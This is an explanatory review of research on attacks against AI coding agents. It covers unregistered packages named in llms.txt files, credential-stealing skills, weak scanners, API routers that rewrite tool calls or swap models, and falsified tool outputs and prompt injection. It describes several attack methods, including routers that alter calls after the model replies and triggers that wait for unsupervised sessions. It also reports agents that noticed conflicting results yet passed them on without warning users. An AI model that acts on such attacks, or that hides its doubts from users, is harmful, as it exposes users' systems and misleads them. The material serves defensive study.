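An llms.txt file, a format Jeremy Howard proposed in September 2024, summarises a website for language models and often explains how to install the site owner's software. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files. A plug-in generated two thirds of them, so the site owners may never have read them closely.

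In August 2026 researchers at Pandex, an Israeli startup, reported what happened when agents followed llms.txt files. According to Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), they scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 files, counting a longer version called llms-full.txt that many sites also publish. Of these, 120 files, each on a different site, pointed to at least one package or domain name that nobody had registered. That is about 1.5% of the files and 2% of the domains. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists likely reasons, including copying errors, renamed or abandoned packages, and documentation that a language model had made up.

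The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, the server received a response from a machine at a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more followed, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from startups. Each response included the chain of programs that had started the installation, which showed that coding agents, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes, were involved.

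Other accounts of the study give different numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* and 三村 (2026), in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認*, both report 8,565 files, 237 bad references and a first response after four minutes. The 237 references could come from 120 files, since one file can contain several. The total number of files differs by exactly 300, which looks like a copying error in one of the accounts.

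三村 also describes tests with five model configurations and two command-line agents. In some runs, the task mentioned only the vendor's name, and the agent found the official documentation by itself and installed the unregistered package.

This is good evidence of exposure, because agents inside large companies ran a stranger's code. Scanning for hostile instructions would have found none, since the vendor wrote the documentation in good faith.

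The study is much weaker evidence of harm. The researchers did not break into the companies' systems, stay on their machines, take data or falsify tool outputs. They have not named the companies, so outsiders can't check the claim. A response to their server does not show whether the package ran on a laptop full of passwords or in an isolated test environment, or whether a person approved the installation. And a few dozen responses cannot show how often agents install the package, because no one knows how many read the same files and installed nothing.

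The researchers did find one name that somebody else had already taken. Documentation from Clerk, a company that provides login services, led agents to a package name that Clerk had not registered on npm. OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026) appears to describe the package that a stranger published under that name in July. It contained no working software, and when installed it sent the names of the user and the machine to an outside address. Security testers often publish similar packages to prove that a name is open to abuse, so the owner's purpose is uncertain. OSV classes the package as an imitation of Clerk's software, but an agent could have installed it by following Clerk's documentation, without mistyping anything. Clerk has since corrected the documentation to name its own package.

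### Catalogues of skills

Agents can also install skills. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) describes a typical skill as a folder of written instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. The paper explains that an agent loads the instructions into its context and may run the scripts with its own permissions. People publish skills in catalogues such as ClawHub, for users of OpenClaw, and skills.sh, owned by the cloud company Vercel. A malicious skill can contain the attack in a script, like any other malicious package, or in the instructions, in which case the agent itself carries out the attack.

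TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, published in August 2026, describes a campaign that Zenity Labs, a security research group, found on skills.sh. The attackers copied existing skills under similar names and left the copies harmless until they had gathered installs. They then added instructions for the agent to collect cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and send them out. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs, though that is not a count of people, and some of the installs came before the skills turned malicious. Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty packages whose names it believes attackers were keeping for later. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but users have to delete installed copies themselves. The campaign stole credentials,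 and the article does not mention falsified outputs.

Confirmed malicious skills make up a small share of the catalogues. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned 150,108 skills in seven catalogues, flagged 620 and confirmed 400 by hand, or about 0.3%. Of those 400, 262 were in three catalogues that already advertised security checks. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) looked at 134,934 skills and confirmed 82 that hid their purpose, or about 0.06%. Reviewers in both studies read only what their own tools had flagged, so both figures are minimums. The second study flagged nothing among 2,512 skills from skills.sh, the catalogue where Zenity later reported its campaign. That sample was small, but even a larger scan on a single day would miss a copied skill that was still harmless.

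Counts of malicious skills also depend on how researchers treat copies. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 on ClawHub, including some that installed malware and some that stole data, and counted republished copies separately. *MalSkillBench* (2026) gathered 703 from public ClawHub repositories and found that they came from a few large campaigns. It lists familiar aims such as credential theft, data theft and taking control of the machine, and concludes that most of the sample is ordinary package abuse in a new setting. A few skills also rewrote the agent's description of its own identity and goals, which changes the agent's behaviour directly, without any tool returning a false answer.

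### What scanners catch

Catalogues and companies use scanners to find malicious packages before anyone installs them. *Context Matters* (2026) found that the ClawHub catalogue's own scanner rated up to 42% of its skills suspicious, and that VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus products, rated 36% suspicious. Perhaps one skill in several hundred has been confirmed as malicious, so nearly all of these warnings must be about something else, such as a skill that needs broad permissions for a legitimate reason. Users who see warnings on a third of skills will probably learn to ignore them.

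The scanners also disagree with each other. Koc (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared three of them on 67,453 skills and found that only 0.69% were flagged by all three. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's final verdict classed as malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, had flagged 14. SkillSpector mostly warns about risky behaviour, which partly explains its low count. *After the Party* (2026), a later study of the same catalogue, found that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 listings. The one that used a language model labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious. The share of skills flagged by VirusTotal had by then fallen to about 8%, which suggests that such rates depend heavily on the date and the settings.

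Tests on known malicious material give a better idea of what scanners miss. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious MCP servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack, and ran two scanners on them. mcp-scan caught four of the 120. It mainly checks tool descriptions, and it has to start a server to scan it, so malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to read the server's code, caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code but only two of the ten that attacked through their tool outputs, a category that includes returning false information.

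*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner on recorded sessions in which agents used tampered servers. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions and 16.3% of the others, which is no better than chance. The study counted a session as malicious only if the harmful change took effect, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been valid warnings about tampered servers that did no harm in that session. The scanner missed most malicious sessions because it reads only the list of tools that a server presents, and an attacker can alter the code behind a tool without changing that list. Another detector, which monitored the software as it ran, flagged every session, including the harmless ones.

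Skill scanners' performance varies across tests. *MalSkillBench* combined its real samples with generated ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, tested scanners on skills from sources not used in its training data.

| Test | Scanner | Malicious items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP servers, Zhao and colleagues | mcp-scan | 4 of 120 | Not reported |
| MCP servers that attack through tool outputs, Zhao and colleagues | AI-Infra-Guard | 2 of 10 | Not reported |
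| MCP sessions, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* | Cisco, tool list only | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Skills, *MalSkillBench* | Cisco, static | 35.6% | About 10% |
| Skills, *MalSkillBench* | Sentry, full | 98.4% | About 23% |
| Skills, *MaliciousSkillBench* | Cisco, local | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Skills, *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Skills, *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillSpector, static | 0% | 0.6% |

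The rows come from different samples and settings, so they can't be used to rank the products. Sentry caught nearly all the malicious skills in one collection but also flagged almost a quarter of the harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* also trained a simple word-based classifier, which caught 95.6% of malicious skills from unfamiliar sources but flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. In a catalogue where one skill in 300 is malicious, even Sentry's lower false-alarm rate would produce about 70 false alarms for each malicious skill caught.

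Some better-looking results come from scanners that look for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes an attacker could exploit, but a malicious server may contain none. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) presents a scanner called SCAN-MCP whose findings were correct 83% of the time on a sample of 100 MCP servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) evaluated a vulnerability scanner and found that 56% of its reports were correct. The scanner did well on problems visible in a single line, such as a dependency with no fixed version, but only about a fifth of its reports were correct when the danger depended on what the program later did with a value.

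Falsified outputs are among the harder attacks for a scanner to detect, because a line of code that replaces one version number with another looks like ordinary text processing. When a server runs on someone else's machine, a customer's scanner usually cannot read the code, and the operator can change it after the scan.

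## API endpoints and the services in between

When an agent calls a remote service, it depends on whoever controls that service at the time. An endpoint can return false data over a valid connection if an attacker has broken into the service, if the settings contain the wrong address, or if the address belongs to an intermediary that rewrites what passes through it.

Codecov, whose software measures how thoroughly a program has been tested, had a break-in of this kind in 2021. From 31 January, an attacker repeatedly altered a script that customers downloaded from Codecov's own address, under Codecov's certificate. The altered script sent passwords and keys from customers' build machines to the attacker. A customer noticed two months later that the script's hash differed from the one Codecov had published on GitHub. An attacker with the same access to the library project's web server could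 falsify the project's security notice.

It can be easier for an attacker to change an agent's settings than to break into a service. The harness connects to whatever address the settings contain, and the attacker's server can pass the certificate check, as a lookalike domain does. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an instruction file, planted in a customer's Downloads folder, that made a coding agent rewrite its own configuration. An attacker could use this method to redirect the agent's API traffic.

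The model is usually a remote service too, and the harness connects to it through an address in the same settings. Many developers deliberately enter an intermediary's address instead.

### Why two encrypted connections are not enough

An API router, also called a relay or gateway, is a service between an agent and the companies that run models. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock, open-source software such as LiteLLM, and small resellers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes that study in detail and explains why people use routers. One key gives access to many companies' models, the router can switch to another provider when one fails, and the price may be lower. Some people also use routers because they cannot easily buy direct access in their country.

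The harness opens a TLS connection to the router, which decrypts the request, encrypts it again and sends it to the model provider over a separate TLS connection. The reply comes back the same way. Each connection keeps out eavesdroppers on the network, but *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the router holds the entire exchange in readable form. The router can change the text before encrypting it again, and neither the harness nor the provider will see an error.

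A company's decrypting proxy is in a similar position, but it works only on machines that trust the company's root certificate. A router needs no special certificate because the developer has named it as the destination. Pinning the router's key wouldn't help, since that would only confirm that the harness had reached the router.

The model's replies pass through the router, and so do tool outputs, even when the harness fetched a page or read a file without the router's involvement. The model has to read the output, so the harness sends it through the router in the next request, usually with the rest of the conversation so far.

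A malicious router could therefore interfere with the library example in two places. It could falsify the tool output by changing 4.2.1 to 4.1.9 in the security notice on its way to the model, which would then request the wrong release. Or it could deliver the genuine notice, let the model request 4.2.1, and change the number in the model's reply. The harness would then carry out a tool call that the model never wrote. Training the model to spot suspicious tool outputs cannot prevent this second attack, because the change happens after the model has replied.

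The harness has no original reply to compare with the one it receives. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signs its tool calls. Xie and colleagues propose running the router inside attested hardware so that its operator can't read the traffic, but ordinary routers don't have this protection.

A company that runs its own router knows who operates it. But the router still holds every message and the company's keys for the model providers, so a flaw in its software can expose both. According to Crosley, one flaw in LiteLLM let any logged-in user make the router send those keys to a destination the user chose. The project released fixes in August 2026.

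### Routers that altered tool calls

Liu and colleagues measured how often routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 routers through Taobao, Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They opened an account with each and sent a coding agent's traffic through it while the agent worked on realistic tasks in a sandbox isolated from the researchers' real systems. The sandbox ran every tool call that came back, and the researchers watched for unexpected network connections, new processes and changes to files. They also seeded the traffic with credentials that nobody else had a legitimate reason to use.

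Nine routers, one paid and eight free, altered tool calls to run an attacker's command or install an attacker's package. Misuse of the planted credentials was more common, with 18 cases. In 17 of them, each involving a different free router, someone used an Amazon cloud credential after it had passed through the router. In the other, someone emptied a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50 after its key had passed through a free router.

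The true numbers could be higher, because the test would have missed routers that copied credentials without using them and routers that misbehaved only under conditions the researchers didn't meet. Two of the nine routers had such conditions. One waited until an account had sent 50 requests, so a developer who tried it with a dozen would have seen nothing wrong. The other altered tool calls only when the agent appeared to be running without human approval on a project written in Rust or Go.

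The counts also don't always show who was responsible, because routers can buy access from other routers. In an example from the study, a developer pays a reseller on Taobao, who buys from an aggregator. The aggregator goes through OpenRouter, a large routing service, which passes the request to the company running the model. Each of them can read and change the messages, but the developer's settings show only the reseller's address.

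The researchers also showed how easily traffic can end up with a stranger. They set up weakly protected routers on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses and waited for others to find them. Operators then sent about two billion tokens of other people's traffic through these decoys (tokens are the word fragments that models process). The traffic included 440 Codex sessions and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was carrying out tool calls without asking for approval. A user whose own router had an honest operator could still have been exposed if that operator relied on a careless supplier.

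These findings cover a cheap, informal market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones were based on two open-source templates. The study left out routers that companies run privately. It also found too few bad routers, one of 28 paid and eight of 400 free, to show whether paid routers are safer.

### Whether coding agents stop an altered call

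The field test could not show whether an ordinary coding agent would have blocked the altered calls, because the sandbox carried out everything it received. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, using their own router and four agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode.

The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each for running hostile code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and tampering with software components. They tried each call on three software repair tasks, altering one reply per run, for a total of 1,200 runs per configuration. To keep the rest of each run the same, the router replayed model replies they had recorded earlier. They also varied how subtle the alterations were.

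None of the four agents blocked any of the altered calls, whether the changes were subtle or crude. The result was the same with four different models behind Claude Code. The router altered the reply after the model had written it, so the model could not reject the call before it ran. Only the harness could have stopped it, and in the main tests the researchers had set the harness to run calls without approval.

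Stricter settings did no better. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to limit the agent to reading, but Fu and colleagues report that this limit was only an instruction to the model. The harness did not enforce it, so the altered call still ran. Some agents also offer automatic review, in which a model checks an action before it runs, but the review requests went through the same router, so the router could tamper with them too.

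The researchers did not test settings in which a person approves each action, so the result does not show that human approval is useless. Developers who read the requests might well stop a command that downloads an unfamiliar program, but far fewer would notice a wrong version number.

The developer might also not notice afterwards that anything had gone wrong. In the runs with different models, the alterations lowered the task success rate by about 0.9 percentage points for two models and 7.3 points for the other two. Three tasks are too few for precise estimates, but the agents generally kept working after carrying out a malicious call.

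Fu and colleagues then added safeguards to Claude Code. An allowlist, which permits only listed web domains and software packages, blocked 30.8% to 44.1% of the altered calls, depending on the type of alteration. Review by a separate model blocked 39.1% to 64.4%. This time the reviewers connected directly to their provider, so the router could not interfere with their verdicts. They still missed at least a third of the calls, partly because they never received file edits, which made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls.

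Both safeguards also interfered with legitimate work. Between 30% and 44% of the calls that the allowlist blocked were harmless. For the reviewing models, the figure ranged from 9% to 53%.

Liu and colleagues had much better results with a similar allowlist, which blocked all 1,000 altered calls and only 1% of harmless commands. The choice of samples probably explains most of the difference. An allowlist can catch a command that contacts an unlisted domain or installs an unlisted package, and every altered call in Liu and colleagues' test did one or the other. Many of the calls that Fu and colleagues wrote did neither. Some, for example, added a bug to the project's code. And when Liu and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew about the allowlist and planned around it, every altered call got through. An allowlist is therefore worth having against careless attackers, but a developer should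 not rely on it to make an untrusted router safe.

### Relays that mostly passed

A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found no malicious alterations in tests of 20 relays in October 2026. The relays offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and ten charged the same or more. The researchers chose relays that had an English website, accepted credit cards or PayPal, and required a deposit of no more than $15. They tested them in two rounds, 11 to 18 days apart.

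The researchers asked for code and installation instructions, and software screened the replies for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses. It flagged 91 of the 3,332 replies from the relays, and the researchers read those and judged them all harmless. If every reply were an independent test, the rate of malicious additions that their method could confirm would be below 0.09%, with 95% confidence. But the replies came from only 20 services and were not independent, because an operator's decision to behave honestly affects all of its replies.

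Responses from the relays did not always follow the limits set in a request. In the first round, the researchers declared a dummy tool and told the model not to use it, but four relays returned a total of 30 calls to it, 24 of them from a single relay. The official services returned none, and neither did the relays in the second round. The calls would have done nothing, and the researchers did not carry them out. They can't tell whether the relays added the calls, the model ignored the instruction, or something went wrong in converting between formats. A harness that relies on the service to enforce its restrictions could run a tool that the developer had switched off, so it should check each call against its own rules.

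Wu and colleagues also looked for signs of model substitution, in which a relay advertises one model but answers with another, usually a cheaper one. Substitution can be harmful for an agent even if the relay alters nothing, because a weaker model may misinterpret a tool output that the advertised model would have interpreted correctly.

For each advertised model, they chose 25 questions that the official service answered reliably and that several cheaper models often got wrong. They asked the relay and the official service each question five times and compared the scores. In the first round, nine of the 20 relays differed noticeably from the official service on at least one model. The largest gap was at a relay whose "Claude Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official version.

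Seven of the nine were cheap relays, but with so few services the link to price could be chance (p = 0.07). In the second round, six of the nine differed again, three no longer did, and two other services had begun to differ. One of these two had matched the official GPT-6 Astra in early October. Later that month, it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly. That would fit a relay that sends part of its traffic to an older model.

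### How the findings fit together

The three studies measured different things, and their results do not conflict.

| Study | Routers | What the researchers sent | Whether they ran returned tool calls | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 428, mostly from Chinese-language markets | Agent tasks and planted credentials | Yes, in a sandbox | Abuse in one part of the market |
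| Fu and colleagues | The researchers' own | Software repair tasks, with replies altered on purpose | Yes, in isolated containers | What agents do once a router is malicious |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 with English websites | Separate questions and requests for code | No | What relays return to simple requests |

Fu and colleagues used a deliberately malicious router, so their result describes the consequences of an attack but not how common such routers are. The other two studies provide evidence about how common they are, but they sampled different markets. Many of the routers in the earlier study were free services from public communities. The later study included only routers with a public website and ordinary payment methods, which probably excluded some of the riskiest operators.

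The difference could also be due to chance. In the earlier study, nine of 428 routers altered tool calls. If the relays in the later study were equally likely to be malicious, and the tests were equally good at catching them, a sample of 20 would contain no malicious relay about 65% of the time. Even at the rate for paid routers alone, one in 28, it would contain none nearly half the time.

The tests were not equally good at catching malicious routers. Those in the earlier study altered tool calls, but Wu and colleagues mainly requested text, which would have given such routers little to alter. Their requests also contained no credentials to steal and did not form the long sessions that a working agent produces. They sent each relay well over 50 requests, enough to outlast the waiting period that one router used. But a relay that looked for an unsupervised agent working on a Rust project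 would not have found one in their traffic. Wu and colleagues say that their result is compatible with attacks found in agent settings.

### What comparison with the official service can detect

The Codecov customer caught the altered script by comparing it with a reference. This works well for a file because two copies of the same release should be identical. But a language model can answer the same question in different words, or propose a different but equally reasonable tool call, so a reply that differs from the official one may still be genuine. Researchers therefore have to compare many replies and look for a difference in the average.

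To find out how sensitive their comparison was, Wu and colleagues simulated dishonest relays by mixing official answers with answers from cheaper models.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Detected when it gives 10% of answers | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
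| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

A relay that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna would almost always have passed the test. These figures probably overstate how well the test works, because the researchers chose the questions partly by testing the same substitutes. A relay that recognised the test questions could also pass by sending them to the genuine model.

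The cause of a difference in scores cannot be determined from the scores alone. A relay may add its own instructions to each request, reuse stored answers, or change how readily the model refuses. In an early trial, Wu and colleagues told the official Claude Opus 5 to refuse explicitly when it didn't know an answer, and it got six of 40 questions right. After they removed that instruction, it got 20 right, though they did not test whether the instruction alone caused the change. One relay in the main study looked worse than the official service only because its model refused 29 of 135 requests, all harmless. The official service's own scores also moved by a few points between collections, so small differences may be noise.

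Quantities that should match, such as the number of input tokens, can be compared more directly. For one question, the official service counted 36 tokens and three relays counted about 4,400. Either a long set of hidden instructions or false accounting would explain the difference. One of these relays billed for the extra tokens.

None of these comparisons can show that an individual reply is trustworthy. A relay that altered one tool call in a thousand would barely change the average score, and one that only copied credentials would not change its replies. A developer could also send every important request to the official service and compare the replies, but would then have little reason to pay for the relay. People who use a relay because the official service isn't available where they live cannot make that comparison.

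## How well agents notice false tool outputs

Comparing many replies can expose a dishonest relay, but an agent in the middle of a task has only one output and must decide whether to act on it.

### What one output can reveal

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, limits how well any reader can do this:

odds of tampering after reading = odds of tampering before × P(output | tampered) / P(output | genuine)

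The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a tool output if someone had tampered with it, divided by the probability of seeing it if nobody had. If an attacker copies a library's real security notice and changes only the version number, the page looks just like a genuine one. The ratio is then close to 1, so even careful reading barely changes the odds that the page was tampered with.

A model's prior knowledge can change how strongly an output suggests tampering. If a model recalls from training that version 4.1.9 came out two years ago, it would assign a very low probability to a genuine notice naming that version as the fix for a flaw announced last week. But if only one output in 10,000 is false, an output that is 1,000 times more likely under tampering still has only about a 1 in 11 chance of being false. To become more certain, the agent needs another channel, such as a source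 that the attacker doesn't control.

The same arithmetic applies to automatic detectors. Suppose again that one output in 10,000 is false, and that a detector catches 90% of the false outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. Out of a million outputs, it would catch 90 of the 100 false ones but also flag about 50,000 genuine ones, so only about 0.18% of its alarms would be real. For at least half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag no more than about one genuine output in 11,000.

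The rate of one in 10,000 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often attackers falsify tool outputs. Honest faults are probably much more common. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent queries with plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter, to 15 public research services. Eleven services returned a normal-looking but wrong result at least once, and one count was 691 times too large. If one output in ten were false, two thirds of the alarms from the detector above would be real.

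Dip and colleagues planted wrong counts in a catalogue that returned only a count, so an agent could not inspect the records behind it. A monitor that had learned what normal answers look like raised an alarm in 3.5% of the runs with a wrong count and 6.2% of the runs without one, so its alarms were useless. A language model acting as a judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the others, but only because the harness had sent extra queries to the catalogue and shown the judge the results.

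### False passages and false citations

Zhan and colleagues implemented their "Man-in-the-Tool" adversary with POTEMKIN, a proxy that alters tool results before the agent receives them. They used it for more than 11,000 runs, using saved copies of search results and papers so that changes on the live web would not affect the comparison. The main experiments used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3.

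In the first group of tests, agents searched for evidence and then judged whether claims were true. When the search results contained no false passages, 7.9% of their verdicts were wrong. The error rate rose to 40.2% when one of the ten passages was false, 55.8% when three were, and 57.9% when five were, so most of the increase came with the first false passage. These rates exclude runs in which the agent declined to give a verdict.

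Writing style also affected how often false passages misled agents. The rate was 54.8% for the neutral style of a news agency, 42.4% for formal text full of citations, and 36.9% for hedged, informal text. When the same claims were worded both cautiously and confidently, agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of the cautious true claims and 6.8% of the confident ones, but the wording made little difference to how often they accepted false claims. The percentages for true claims appear to represent about ten and five errors, so that difference rests on very few cases.

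The second group of tests asked agents to write literature reviews. Agents could search a collection of real papers, open one and follow its references, with up to ten tool calls per task. The researchers hid fake papers with circular references among the real ones. Agents entered these traps in 59.1% of runs, and those that did spent about 55% of their reading steps on fake papers. Few agents looped more than once. In about 31% of runs the agent completed one loop and ran out of steps, and in 27% it accepted the fakes without looping.

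Crude fakes, such as papers from invented journals, trapped agents in 26.4% of runs, compared with 55.4% for the most convincing fakes. Llama 3 entered traps in only 5.6% of runs, but this doesn't show good judgement, because it opened a paper and followed a reference in just eight of 450 runs, and seven of those ended in a trap.

Zhan and colleagues then repeated part of the study with newer models, using 100 tasks per test and making half of the search passages false.

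| Model | Wrong verdicts with false passages | Runs that entered a citation trap | Reading steps spent on fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 46.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 52.8% |
| Mean | 42.5% | 72.7% | 35.9% |

The mean rate of wrong verdicts fell from 58.4% for the older models to 42.5% for the newer ones, although the researchers don't report how often the newer models err without false passages. They describe the rate of trap entry as essentially unchanged, but that is true only if Llama 3 is left out of the earlier average.

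They also argue that resistance to one attack often makes an agent more vulnerable to the other. The newer results don't fit this claim well, since the two models that best resisted false passages also entered the fewest traps. Their statistical analysis supports the weaker claim that the features that predict success for one attack do little to predict success for the other. Testing an agent only against false passages therefore doesn't show that it will cope with false citations.

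POTEMKIN covers only fact-checking and citations, whereas a coding agent can at least run a program and see whether it works. Developers have since replaced these models with newer ones.

### Outputs that carry instructions

Many tests of altered tool outputs actually measure prompt injection. For *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built malicious MCP tools and used them to run 2,000 attacks on ten models. In one type of attack, the tool returned a false error message telling the agent to do something harmful before the tool would work. These attacks succeeded 39.2% of the time on average, but 85.25% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.1 and only 1.31% against GPT-5.

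GPT-5's result is weak evidence that it recognises false outputs, because another attack in the same benchmark worked on it 75% of the time. In that attack, a tool falsely reported that another tool had replaced it, and the replacement then asked for information it didn't need. GPT-5 seems to have resisted strange commands but often accepted a false statement about which tool to use.

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, altered the tool response at the last step of 200 tasks. Every attack planted instructions telling the agent to leak the user's data, change the task, or add something to its answer. GPT-4o leaked data in 86% of cases, changed the task in 26% and added to its answer in 34.7%.

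A separate experiment in the same study comes closer to testing a falsified output. The researchers inserted an earlier tool call containing a wrong value, so the tool returned a result for the wrong input. The response contained no instructions to misbehave. GPT-4o's task completion rate fell by only 2.4 percentage points, while the rates for the six open models fell by between 10.6 and 23.3 points. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

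*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) mostly tested ordinary breakdowns rather than planted instructions or false facts. A proxy made websites return network errors, server errors or half-loaded pages to agents that used a browser. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic website copies, an agent running GPT-4o completed 12.4% of tasks normally, 3.7% with network errors and 5.3% with server errors. An error page is easy to notice, but the agent often gave up instead of reloading it. When the researchers added an instruction to refresh the page, success rose to 7.1% with network errors and 9.0% with server errors.

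Kara and colleagues also showed agents a pop-up offering a fake prize. GPT-4o clicked on it in 109 of 112 tasks. It reported 88 of the tasks as impossible, but usually after landing on the wrong website. The pop-up combined a false claim with an invitation to act, so the result doesn't show which of them misled the agent.

### Plausible falsehoods and newer models

Two studies from September 2026 include more recent models and use tool outputs that contain false facts but no instructions. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with altered results from web searches, from another AI agent that summarised documents, and from a program that did arithmetic. It measured how often the false content appeared in the final answer.

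With web search, the models adopted 68.0% of plausible falsehoods, such as a former German chancellor named as the current one. They adopted 36.9% of invented names and implausible figures, and 12.6% of answers unrelated to the question. Bayes' rule would predict this pattern, because a model's background knowledge gives it little reason to reject a name that was correct until recently.

People give agents search tools because models' knowledge goes out of date, so an agent is sometimes right to change its answer after a search. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that a model could answer correctly without the tool. On these questions, plausible false search results still replaced the correct answer 56.4% of the time. For example, all 14 models answered correctly without the tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer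 to Albert II, a monkey, when they were given altered results.

Stronger models did somewhat better. On a smaller set of 90 questions, plausible falsehoods from web search had these effects:

| Model | False answers adopted | Correct answers replaced by false ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

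The differences between these models are too small to rank them, given the number of questions.

The arithmetic tests suggest that agents trust a tool's output more than the same output from a user. Across six models, agents adopted 40.2% of the plausible false numbers when a program they had run returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. The two situations differed in other ways, including whether the agent had a tool available, so the source of the number may not explain the whole gap.

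Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested agents that analyse data. They used a proxy that changed what the tool reported about a table but left the table itself unchanged. For example, the tool might report that Store A had the highest revenue when the table showed Store B. Without false outputs, agents using a GPT model in three different harnesses succeeded on 92% to 99% of 118 tasks. False outputs lowered their success rates by 26 to 39 percentage points, even though the agents could still check the original tables, which had no more than 12 rows.

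Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Newer models may be better at detecting a false output that conflicts with information they already have, but greater ability can't help much when the output is consistent with all of that information.

### Doubts that do not change the answer

Agents sometimes notice a problem and use the false result anyway. In the arithmetic tests, Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models had adopted a false number. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of these runs and included the correct number in 64% to 73%. Conflicts were mentioned less often in the reasoning of the other models they examined, though only summaries were available for some of those models.

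Users rarely learn of these doubts. Across the search and arithmetic tests, 4.2% of the answers that contained false content included a warning about it. One model, Muse Glimmer, produced most of the warnings, and without it the figure was 1.5%.

The researchers also trained a simple statistical classifier on the internal activity of three open models doing arithmetic. It separated true tool results from false ones almost perfectly, even when the models accepted both. The models therefore had information that could have exposed the error but did not use it. Detecting false results may be easier in arithmetic, where a model can often work out the answer itself, than with a version number it has never seen.

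*Don't Blindly Trust It* (June 2026) found that misleading tool results made agents wordier and more visibly uncertain, but the agents could still follow the bad evidence. An agent that writes "this should be verified" may therefore not have verified anything.

### Whether warnings help

Developers can warn agents that their tools may be wrong. Yang and colleagues tested several such instructions on six models. Telling agents to compare results with their own knowledge reduced the adoption of false search results by 7.8 percentage points, but it also made agents reject some correct results. Telling them to make further tool calls when results conflicted helped less but did not reduce accuracy. Labeling the search results as low-reliability lowered adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, but someone would first have to know which results to label. Further training was not much more effective.

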